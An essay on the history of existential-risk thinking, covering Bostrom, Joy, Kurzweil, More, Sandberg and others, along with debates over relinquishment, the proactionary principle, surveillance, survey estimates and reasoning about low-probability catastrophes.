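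Bostrom had meanwhile been rewriting his theory. A 2011 draft was titled *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*, but he published it under the more modest title *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. His grid for classifying risks by scope and severity now had more categories. Scope could be personal, local, global, trans-generational or pan-generational, the last affecting all or nearly all future generations. Severity could be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. Existential risks were both pan-generational and crushing. He did not rank them again, but he named machine superintelligence, advanced nanotechnology, totalitarianism, simulation and synthetic biology as areas that researchers were likely to neglect.

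The poetic names of the four classes went too:

| 2002 | 2013 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Intelligent life ends before it reaches technological maturity |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | It survives but never reaches maturity |
| Shriek | Flawed realisation | It reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value |
| Whimper | Partly flawed realisation, partly subsequent ruination | A good start decays, or later events destroy it |

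Subsequent ruination is a smaller class than the old whimpers, because Bostrom moved slow decline through competition into flawed realisation, where the fault is present from the start. He kept the new class mainly for later misfortunes, such as an attack by aliens, and thought the best way to prevent these was to reach maturity in good condition. The revised scheme also deals better with machines that replace us. If they built a rich and capable civilisation but were not conscious, that would be a flawed realisation, because nobody would be there to enjoy it.

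Bostrom spelled out the arithmetic behind Maxipok. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each lives about a century, 10¹⁶ people could still be born. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would therefore be worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. He considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out space travel and uploaded minds. He also assumed that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. Those who think we owe nothing to merely possible people will reject that assumption. The philosopher James Lenman had argued that it hardly matters when humanity ends, as long as it is not too soon.

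Bostrom therefore offered reasons that do not depend on adding up lives. Humanity may be a shared project that we should not abandon, or an inheritance that we hold for our descendants. He also argued that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should keep our options open until we are wiser. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which cannot make itself safe by saving fuel and hovering. It has to burn fuel faster for a while to reach a place where it can coast.

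Readers have to accept less to agree with this argument than with the 2002 paper, and Bostrom lowered the requirement further by replacing posthumanity with "technological maturity". He defines maturity as productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible. A civilisation qualifies if it could easily develop and deploy all of its possible technologies, even if it doesn't use them all. So a mature society could decide to stay recognisably human, although Bostrom might still judge the result a flawed realisation if the society wasted most of what it could have achieved. But he also wrote that permanently ruling out the transformation of human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Under his definition, a society that gave up the necessary technologies for good would have suffered permanent stagnation, however contented its members were.

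## Should dangerous technologies be given up, guarded against or pressed ahead with?

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in an essay for *Wired* magazine that people should give up some kinds of research. Joy (2000) recounts in the essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, that Kurzweil had alarmed him. The two met in a hotel bar at a conference in the autumn of 1998, and Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. The passage that troubled him most imagined people so dependent on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. On the next page he learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's.

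Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials, and biological and chemical weapons had usually taken large programmes, but Joy expected the new technologies to let individuals do comparable harm with knowledge alone. He had little faith in defences. He thought Drexler's active shield might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body, and that developing any shield would create dangers as bad as those it was meant to prevent. He thought the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

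Joy cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, on the reasoning that they would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states or terrorists could then copy them easily. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The precedent is weaker than Joy thought, because the Soviet Union signed the convention, which provided for no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its own programme. Joy did see that verification would be hard. Inspectors would have to look inside companies and computer networks, scientists would have to swear an ethical oath and report colleagues who broke it, and everyone would lose some privacy. But he mentioned only in passing that giving up genetics, unlike giving up germ warfare, would also mean losing cures.

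Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. In Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asks whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. If we can't settle that in hindsight, he says, we can hardly judge an invention in advance. But people who want to press ahead face the same problem, since they are also judging in advance.

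### Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment

Kurzweil often defended Joy in public against people who thought Joy's scenarios were technically impossible, but he disagreed with Joy about the remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he says that the question is the "granularity" of relinquishment. Kaczynski wanted to give up technology as a whole, Joy wanted to give up certain fields, and Kurzweil wanted to give up only particular designs within a field.

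His main argument against giving up a whole field is that a field isn't one project that somebody could stop. Nanotechnology, for example, is where a general trend towards smaller devices leads, and thousands of teams contribute to it for different reasons. If governments banned it, the work would go underground, and the least responsible people would have the expertise to themselves. (On the entanglement of good and bad technologies he quotes Kaczynski with approval, which must have been an odd experience for Joy.)

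Kurzweil gave two examples of giving up only a narrow part of a technology. Under a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, engineers would refrain from building anything that could replicate in the natural environment. They could also refrain from building replicators that carry their own instructions. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to get its code from a secure central server before it could copy itself, so cutting off the signal would stop the copying. Living things carry their own instructions in every cell, so Kurzweil concluded that nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in this respect. Both rules guard well against accidents but would not stop someone who wanted to cause a disaster, so he also called for regulators, new defensive technologies and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

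Kurzweil took comfort from the history of computer viruses. Experts had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but programmers developed an "immune system" of defences, and he put the damage at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit we get from computers. He expected people to respond far more intensely to replicators that could kill. The analogy leaves out that programmers improve their defences mostly by studying machines that are already infected, which, unlike people, can be wiped and restarted. In 2020 researchers had Covid-19 vaccines authorised within a year of learning the virus's genome. This was a record, but well over a million people had already died.

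In October 2005, Kurzweil and Joy agreed that the genome of the 1918 influenza virus should not have been published. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, which killed some 50 million people, and the American health department had put its full genome in a public database, a condition *Science* set for publishing the research. Kurzweil first demanded that the department take the data down, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005). A few days later, he and Joy called publication "extremely foolish" in *A recipe for destruction* (2005), an article in *The New York Times*. They argued that nobody would publish precise plans for an atomic bomb, and that the genome was more dangerous. A bomb-maker with a design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, they reasoned, but someone with the genome could add its eight genes to an ordinary flu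 virus. They also thought a virus could kill tens of millions of people, compared with perhaps a million for an atomic bomb in a city.

Supporters of publication replied that the genome would help scientists detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy thought scientists could get most of that benefit without the risk. Researchers could describe a particular mutation that made the virus so deadly, and share the full sequence only with colleagues who gave security assurances. They also wanted a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses, natural or man-made.

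The article shows how much Joy and Kurzweil had in common. Withholding a genome limits the pursuit of knowledge, as Joy wanted, but only one piece of it, as Kurzweil wanted. The case also shows the practical weakness of narrow relinquishment. Somebody has to be in a position to say no at the right moment, and here the researchers, the journal and the government had all approved publication. Joy and Kurzweil themselves compared their request to getting horses back into a barn.

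### More's reply and the proactionary principle

More was angrier, calling relinquishment both unworkable and "ethically appalling" in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised great benefits and military power. They had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. If conscientious countries alone held back, they would disarm themselves and leave the technologies to the hateful and the authoritarian. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster while also working on protections. Like Kurzweil, he accepted some voluntary relinquishment of inherently dangerous designs where engineers had a safer route.

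The disarmament argument is good when knowledge of a weapon helps people defend against it, as knowledge of a virus helps them make a vaccine. It fails when attack is much easier than defence, because a responsible laboratory that develops the weapon first has mainly shown everyone else how to make it.

His ethical objection was that relinquishment would condemn billions of people to diseases that the new technologies might cure. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity", and he thought later generations would look back in horror at our acceptance of it. The phrase blurs the difference between people dying one at a time, while others carry on their work and raise their children, and everyone dying at once, with nobody left to do so. He also wrote that even if relinquishment improved our odds of survival, it would not necessarily be the right choice, because he valued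 knowledge and progress and found mere survival inadequate. Joy could accept this as one man's preference about how to live, but a policy based on it would risk the lives of people who don't share it.

In 2004 More turned this outlook into a decision procedure. He drafted it after the Extropy Institute's online summit that February, to replace the precautionary principle, which was already in many environmental treaties. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More distinguishes a strong form of precaution from a weak one. He quotes the Wingspread Declaration as an example of the strong form. Under that declaration, people should take precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even without scientific proof of cause and effect, and the proponent of an activity bears the burden of proof. He also quotes a blunter version, without naming anyone who holds it, that would permit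 no new technology until science had proved it harmless. The weak form, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992, covers only serious or irreversible damage. Under it, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

More's first draft had seven rules, which are easier to judge when applied to a real proposal, such as releasing a gene drive against malaria. A mosquito normally passes a gene variant to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the other, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and it can spread through a wild population even if it makes females sterile. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London used one to wipe out caged populations of the mosquito that carries malaria in much of Africa. The table compares More's rules with the strong precautionary principle as he understands it.

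| More's rule | For the gene drive | Strong precaution |
|---|---|---|
| People are free to innovate, and those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof | Opponents must make the case for delay | Researchers must first prove the drive harmless |
| Judge risks by science, not popular perception | Rely on cage trials and ecological models | Any open scientific question is a reason to wait |
| Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones | Malaria comes before a possible ecological upset | The possible upset is enough to prevent release |
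| Treat natural and technological risks alike | Deaths from the parasite count as much as harm from the drive | Only harm from the drive counts |
| Count lost opportunities and the risks of alternatives | Add up the deaths during a delay, and the harm from insecticides | Delay costs nothing |
| Restrict only harm that is both probable and severe, and in proportion | Perhaps confine the first release to an island | Allow no release before proof |
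| Put people before other species, immediate and certain threats before distant and uncertain ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones | Mostly favours release, but the drive may be irreversible | Offers no ranking |

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so More's rules do much better here than the strong precautionary principle. Researchers can't prove that the gene drive is harmless in the wild without releasing it, so the strong principle amounts to a permanent ban, and its supporters never have to count the children who die in the meantime. But many advocates of precaution hold something closer to the Rio version, which would allow a carefully monitored island trial. More claims that all versions are inadequate, but most of the faults he lists, such as putting the burden of proof on the innovator and assuming that restrictions do no harm, apply to the strong version.

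The rules also conflict. Deaths from malaria are immediate and certain, while ecological damage is distant and uncertain but could be permanent, and the last rule gives priority to both kinds of threat. More gave no weights for settling such conflicts. A revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), lists ten components, although it says there are nine. It adds, among other things, a duty to hear everyone a decision may affect, which would include the villagers near a release site, and a date for reviewing each decision. The review date is a sensible safeguard against needless restrictions, but a government can't undo the release of a gene drive once the mosquitoes have spread.

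The conflict is worse when a technology threatens everyone. More would restrict an activity only if the harm is severe and has "significant probability", so a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction might not qualify. But he also says to prefer the measure with the highest expected value. On Bostrom's arithmetic about future lives, reducing that chance would be worth more than almost anything else a government could do, so this second rule would favor restriction.

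### Getting the protection first

Bostrom agreed with More and Kurzweil that nobody could enforce a complete ban on a technology with large commercial potential. A ban on chemicals that destroy ozone can work even if a few factories cheat, but a single breach of a ban on replicators that can survive outdoors might end humanity. Bostrom concluded in 2002 that governments and researchers should concentrate on the order in which technologies arrive, because they can influence it. He called for "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, for instance, they should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay the development and spread of biological weapons.

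Timing matters even if every possible technology eventually arrives. Suppose a dangerous technology brings a 2 per cent chance of disaster in each year before a defence exists. If the defence comes twenty years later, the chance of disaster in the meantime is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If it comes five years later, the chance is just under 10 per cent. Delaying the technology by fifteen years has the same effect as bringing the defence forward by fifteen years, because only the gap between them counts. If no defence ever comes, delay only postpones the disaster.

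Kurzweil's Manhattan Project against viruses and More's call for work on protections fit the part of this policy that speeds some technologies up. Bostrom added the part that slows others down, and a view about which technology should come first. In 2002 he counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early. He granted that it would be dangerous, but he thought people would have to face that danger eventually, and a superintelligence could then help them develop defences against nanotechnology. Having nanotechnology first, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer. This reasoning is valid if the danger from superintelligence is the same whenever it arrives, but if people could reduce that danger by preparing for longer, hurrying might be a mistake.

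The policy requires someone to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, and often they are the same, as with the 1918 flu genome. Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024) quotes John von Neumann's 1955 remark that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together "to separate the lions from the lambs". Bostrom suggests starting with the clearer cases. He says scientists should not work on biological weapons, or on using lasers to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for easier bombs. They should also think twice before speeding up machines that synthesise DNA. This advice is useful to scientists and funders who already care about the long-term outcome, but it gives nobody else a reason to comply.

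### The urn of inventions

By 2019 Bostrom thought that getting the order right might not be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He puts this down to luck rather than care. We also can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent anything.

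He illustrates the luck with nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a state could easily produce. Bostrom then imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Few physicists would have listened if Szilard had asked them to stop publishing without saying why, and explaining would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but expelled students would have guessed the reason. In what Bostrom considers the optimistic version, the government might have tried to confiscate all the world's glass after the first cities burned.

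According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent every seriously illegal act. No world body can reliably solve coordination problems when countries' vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, with many acting out of self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they may be more than one person in a million, which would be at least 8,000 people today.

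A black ball could also cause a catastrophe without a fanatic. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, sane governments might go to war out of fear of each other. If a cheap and profitable process slowly damaged the climate, millions of ordinary people might use it. Scientists might destroy the world through an honest mistake about an experiment.

In his reply to Joy, More also suggested using technology to "debug human nature" and so make people less destructive. That may be worthwhile for other reasons, but Bostrom estimates that even halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the danger from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. We don't know how many attackers a future weapon would require, so he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, orders of magnitude. If the possible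 requirement spans six orders, halving the residual helps in only a twentieth of cases, and if it spans three, in a tenth.

Bostrom also rejects stopping all invention, because he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. The remaining options are policing and world government. To show what very effective policing might involve, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Since a single uncontrolled country could undo the protection, some authority would also have to make every state take part, including those whose constitutions protect privacy.

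Bostrom's case for these measures depends on the hypothesis, which he regards as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says it provides a reason for more surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He doesn't judge whether the reasons for these measures outweigh the reasons against them. He has in mind police who could suppress acts that almost everyone condemns, and a world authority that would need to settle only the gravest disputes. But he doesn't think we can safely wait until a black ball appears, because building such institutions would take many years. The nuclear powers have known for decades about the danger their weapons pose and have still not removed it.

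Critics object that these powers would be dangerous, and Bostrom lists much of their case. A despot could use such powers to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, and if a bad ideology captured a world government, it "could be game over for political progress". He says he leaves these dangers largely aside because they are already well known. But by his own definition, a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential disaster, so he should not have set them aside like ordinary drawbacks.

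The catastrophe Bostrom wants to prevent may not be permanent. He counts civilisation as devastated if 15 per cent of the world's people die, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. A government that accepted a small risk of permanent tyranny to avoid a terrible but temporary disaster would therefore violate Maxipok, his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential disaster. This conflict disappears if the black ball would itself cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions this stricter hypothesis but uses the lower threshold for most of the paper, because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept it to prevent repeated destruction of whole regions. They might, but they would still have to consider whether the surveillance could ever be removed.

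He also mentions less drastic measures that would work against some black balls. Governments could vet people who work in certain laboratories. They could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This resembles Merkle's broadcast architecture, where anyone who wants to make copies must also go through a central point that can refuse. Controlling DNA production this way would not protect against a weapon made of glass and batteries, but it would be far easier to undo if the people in charge abused it.

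### Sandberg on several lines of defence

Sandberg has paid more attention to what happens after prevention fails. In "Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" (2020), he, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Max Daniel distinguish three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild. Humanity dies out only if all three fail, so the probability of extinction is the product of each layer's probability of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. If a disaster has a 20 per cent chance of starting, a 50 per cent chance of then going global and a 10 per cent chance of then killing everyone, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and halving any one of the three probabilities would halve that risk.

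Governments should therefore improve whichever layer is cheapest to improve, often one they have neglected. A stockpile of food that could feed people through years without harvests would help after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, and nobody has to predict which is coming. But layers can fail together, since someone who designs a plague to kill everyone may also plan to defeat quarantine and reach remote shelters. The approach also has an advantage for people who fear Bostrom's remedy, because a country can build up its own response and resilience without watching its neighbours' citizens.

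Sandberg has long distrusted concentrated power, but in a 2016 paper with Bostrom and the philosopher Thomas Douglas, he described a danger in leaving decisions to many independent people. Suppose five laboratories can each publish a harmful discovery, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, and with twenty laboratories it is 88 per cent. They called this the unilateralist's curse, and proposed that scientists in such a position consider their colleagues' judgement as well as their own. Distributed defence is therefore compatible with collective decisions about what to release. More's freedom to innovate is harder to reconcile with such decisions, since under his rules an innovator may go ahead unless someone has proved them wrong.

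### Recoverable and unrecoverable failures

More wants people to learn "by acting" as well as by thinking ahead, and fears that a society which forbids experiments will lose its capacity to make decisions. Bostrom argued in 2002 that nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone. Both are right about some failures, and the history of refrigerants shows how much it matters whether a failure leaves survivors who can learn from it.

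Early refrigerators used gases that were poisonous or flammable. Around 1930 chemists replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which seemed ideal because they did not burn or poison anyone. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to phase the chemicals down. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. After scientists noticed illegal emissions in 2018 and traced many to eastern China, the emissions fell again.

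Strong precaution would have kept the poisonous gases in people's kitchens, and nobody in 1930 could have foreseen the danger that mattered. A global surveillance system would have been far more than was needed, since the treaty survived some cheating. So far the case favours More. But from 1974 to 1985 the harm was largely hypothetical, and anyone following his rule of dealing with proven threats first would have had good reason to wait. Several countries banned CFCs in spray cans during those years, and trial and error worked partly because some people acted before the harm was certain.

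It also worked because the chemistry happened to be favourable. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed similar compounds containing bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. In that case, he thought, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, probably before anyone understood the cause. Inventors no more reckless than the real ones would have done far more harm through bad luck.

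Some failures allow no second chance. With Bostrom's virus that spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill, people would learn of the danger too late to act on it. The risk of such a failure also grows with each new attempt. If people try a thousand innovations, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, even if each looked like a good bet on its own. Gains from good innovations can offset losses from bad ones only while failures are recoverable, because an unrecoverable failure rules out later gains.

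More could reply that engineers can usually test parts of a dangerous system safely, for example by studying a replicator in a sealed chamber or designing it so that it can't survive outside. This is a good answer for accidents, but it doesn't help against someone who wants the disaster, or where the dangerous behaviour appears only at full scale. Bostrom's position has a problem too, because prevention also gives no feedback. A government that bans a harmless technology never finds out that it was harmless, and enough such mistakes could produce the stagnation he fears. More's review dates would help, since officials would have to reconsider their decisions.

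The two approaches suit different cases fairly well. More's presumption of freedom is better when a failure would be local or reversible. But when one failure could be final and somebody can describe how it would happen, the innovator should have to answer them before proceeding, even if the probability is small. More could accept this by dropping his demand for a significant probability in such cases. Telling the cases apart is hard, and the urn as Bostrom first describes it doesn't help, because nobody can predict a ball's colour. He suggests imagining that the balls also have textures, which give some clue to their colour before anyone draws them. Self-replication, the property that worried Joy, is one such texture.

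### Is existential risk an un-transhumanist idea?

The sociologist Steve Fuller thinks that Bostrom has abandoned the spirit of transhumanism. He made the complaint in 2015 in an article for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded. Bostrom, he says, "treats risk as a threat rather than as an opportunity", which makes his outlook precautionary rather than proactionary. Fuller's model of the opposite outlook is Herman Kahn, the American strategist who planned for life after a nuclear war. Kahn asked how the survivors might rebuild, and Fuller argues that such planning produced useful inventions even though the war never came. He gives the internet as an example. (The engineers who built its forerunner mainly wanted to share expensive computers, although other researchers had designed networks to survive an attack.)

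In a second IEET article, from 2016, Fuller adds that we are neither powerful enough to annihilate all of humanity nor too weak to recover from our errors. If both claims were true, no man-made disaster could cause extinction. But he offers little evidence for either, and the absence of nuclear war during the Cold War doesn't show that people would have recovered from one. Since Bostrom judges risks by the best information available, Fuller would need to show that recovery is assured, not just likely, before he could take a danger off the list.

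The charge of excessive caution also fits poorly with what Bostrom wrote. In a footnote to his 2002 paper, he accepted only the core of the precautionary principle, that we must act on our best estimates of risk even if there later turns out to have been no danger. He thought stronger versions, such as those that shift the burden of proof, could "easily become unreasonably simplistic". He also called for a "proactive approach" to existential risks two years before More published his own principle, although Bostrom meant foresight and preventive action rather than freedom to experiment. Most importantly, a follower of the strong precautionary principle can accept permanent stagnation, which is a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

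Fuller is right that Bostrom focuses mostly on what could go wrong, and a reader of the 2019 paper might not realise that Bostrom is a transhumanist. He is also right that planning for recovery deserves more effort, and such planning fits within Sandberg's layer of resilience. But Fuller goes well beyond More. Under the proactionary principle, people accept risks for their benefits and try to reduce the harm. More never suggested that they should treat the deaths of a quarter or half of humanity, the range Fuller cites from Kahn, as an opportunity for innovation. Fuller concedes that people who do not survive such a transition may see it differently.

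## How did they put numbers on catastrophes that have never happened?

Anyone who wants to treat final failures differently from recoverable ones has to estimate how likely the final ones are. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but human extinction has never happened. In 2002 Bostrom could offer only his personal opinion that the chance of existential disaster was at least 25 per cent. Sandberg did much of the later work on the problem, usually with colleagues at Oxford, and most of it is about how such estimates go wrong.

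### A questionnaire in Oxford

In July 2008 Bostrom and Sandberg's institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, and the two men gave the participants an informal questionnaire. They asked for a best guess at the chance that each of eight kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone, before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, though not how many people had replied:

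| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
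| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The last column need not total 19 per cent, because the causes overlap (a nuclear war is also a war) and medians don't necessarily add up. The respondents feared human inventions far more than nature, and their median estimate for extinction by an engineered pandemic was forty times that for a natural one. They also seem to have thought that a superintelligence that killed a billion people would kill everyone, since they gave both outcomes the same chance.

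Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, which would raise the medians if some of those blanks meant zero. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total for a risk when its parts are listed separately. The makeup of the group is a bigger problem, because people who find human extinction far-fetched seldom attend a four-day conference about it, and probably no one there was an expert on all eight causes. The survey is good evidence of what a self-selected group of mostly academic specialists believed in 2008, but it doesn't show that their estimates were accurate.

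Some of the smaller disasters have since happened. Wars since 2008 have killed well over a million people. Covid-19 has killed millions, which fits the respondents' 60 per cent estimate for a natural pandemic if the virus had a natural origin. But history is a good guide to disasters of that size, so the respondents could estimate them well and still be badly wrong about extinction.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

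Physicists have much better theories to work with, and the probabilities they give can be extremely small. At the same conference, Michelangelo Mangano of the European laboratory CERN discussed the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together and was due to start in September. Some people feared that it would make a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

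That autumn Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why nobody should simply adopt a calculated figure of this kind. A scientist who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

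Suppose, to take their example, that a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. So the total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The total would be practically the same if the report's figure had been 10⁻⁴⁰.

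The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if readers scrutinised every journal as closely as the leading ones. They distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet. The designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model left out the effect of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

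Longer arguments leave more room for error. A safety study for an earlier American collider needed about thirty steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in ten thousand of being wrong, the argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of failing, more than a million times the risk it was meant to measure.

The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument leaves us where we were before we read it, so this term is roughly the probability that a well-informed person would have given without it. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. If we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive the probability of disaster must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in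 ten thousand of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist could reply that 0.15 per cent is already absurdly high for a disaster that requires several speculative effects at once. The collider has since run for years without harm, but it would probably have done so even if the risk had been one in a thousand.

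They did praise how Mangano and the physicist Steven Giddings built their case. The pair first argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would keep its electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If that was also wrong, black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers cases where the previous one fails, so the chance that all three are wrong is much smaller than the chance that any one is, provided that they don't share a mistake.

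An error in a safety argument could mean that the true risk is higher or lower, but doubt about the argument raises the estimate because a figure of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Some critics objected that nobody can prove it safe even to drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues answered that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also applied the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90 per cent chance that it fails and the report's one in a billion should stand, the estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

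### Disasters that leave no witnesses

For natural disasters, scientists can consult a record of craters, volcanic ash and ice. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this record makes the world look safer than it is, because nobody is left to study the geology of a planet where such a disaster killed everyone.

A thousand Earth-like planets can illustrate their simplest model. Suppose that over a certain period each planet has an even chance of a volcanic eruption so large that the planet's intelligent species has only a one in ten chance of surviving. About 500 planets have the eruption, and the species survives on 50 of them. It also survives on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of these 550 planets, only 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times higher. The gap widens as the disaster gets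 deadlier, and if it always kills everyone, the surviving species never find a trace of one, however common it is.

The effect should matter most for dangers that people estimate mainly from the Earth's own past, such as supervolcanoes. For asteroids, astronomers can also count the objects now in the sky. Ćirković and colleagues applied the argument to colliders as well. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees had reasoned that colliders must be safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at far higher energies for billions of years. But even if such collisions could destroy planets, we would still find ourselves on one that had survived. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by using the Earth's age. If such disasters were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare.

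In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but denies that survivors should raise their estimates of the risk because of it. The thousand planets show what survivors will see if the chance is one in two, but geologists know only what they see and have to infer the chance from it.

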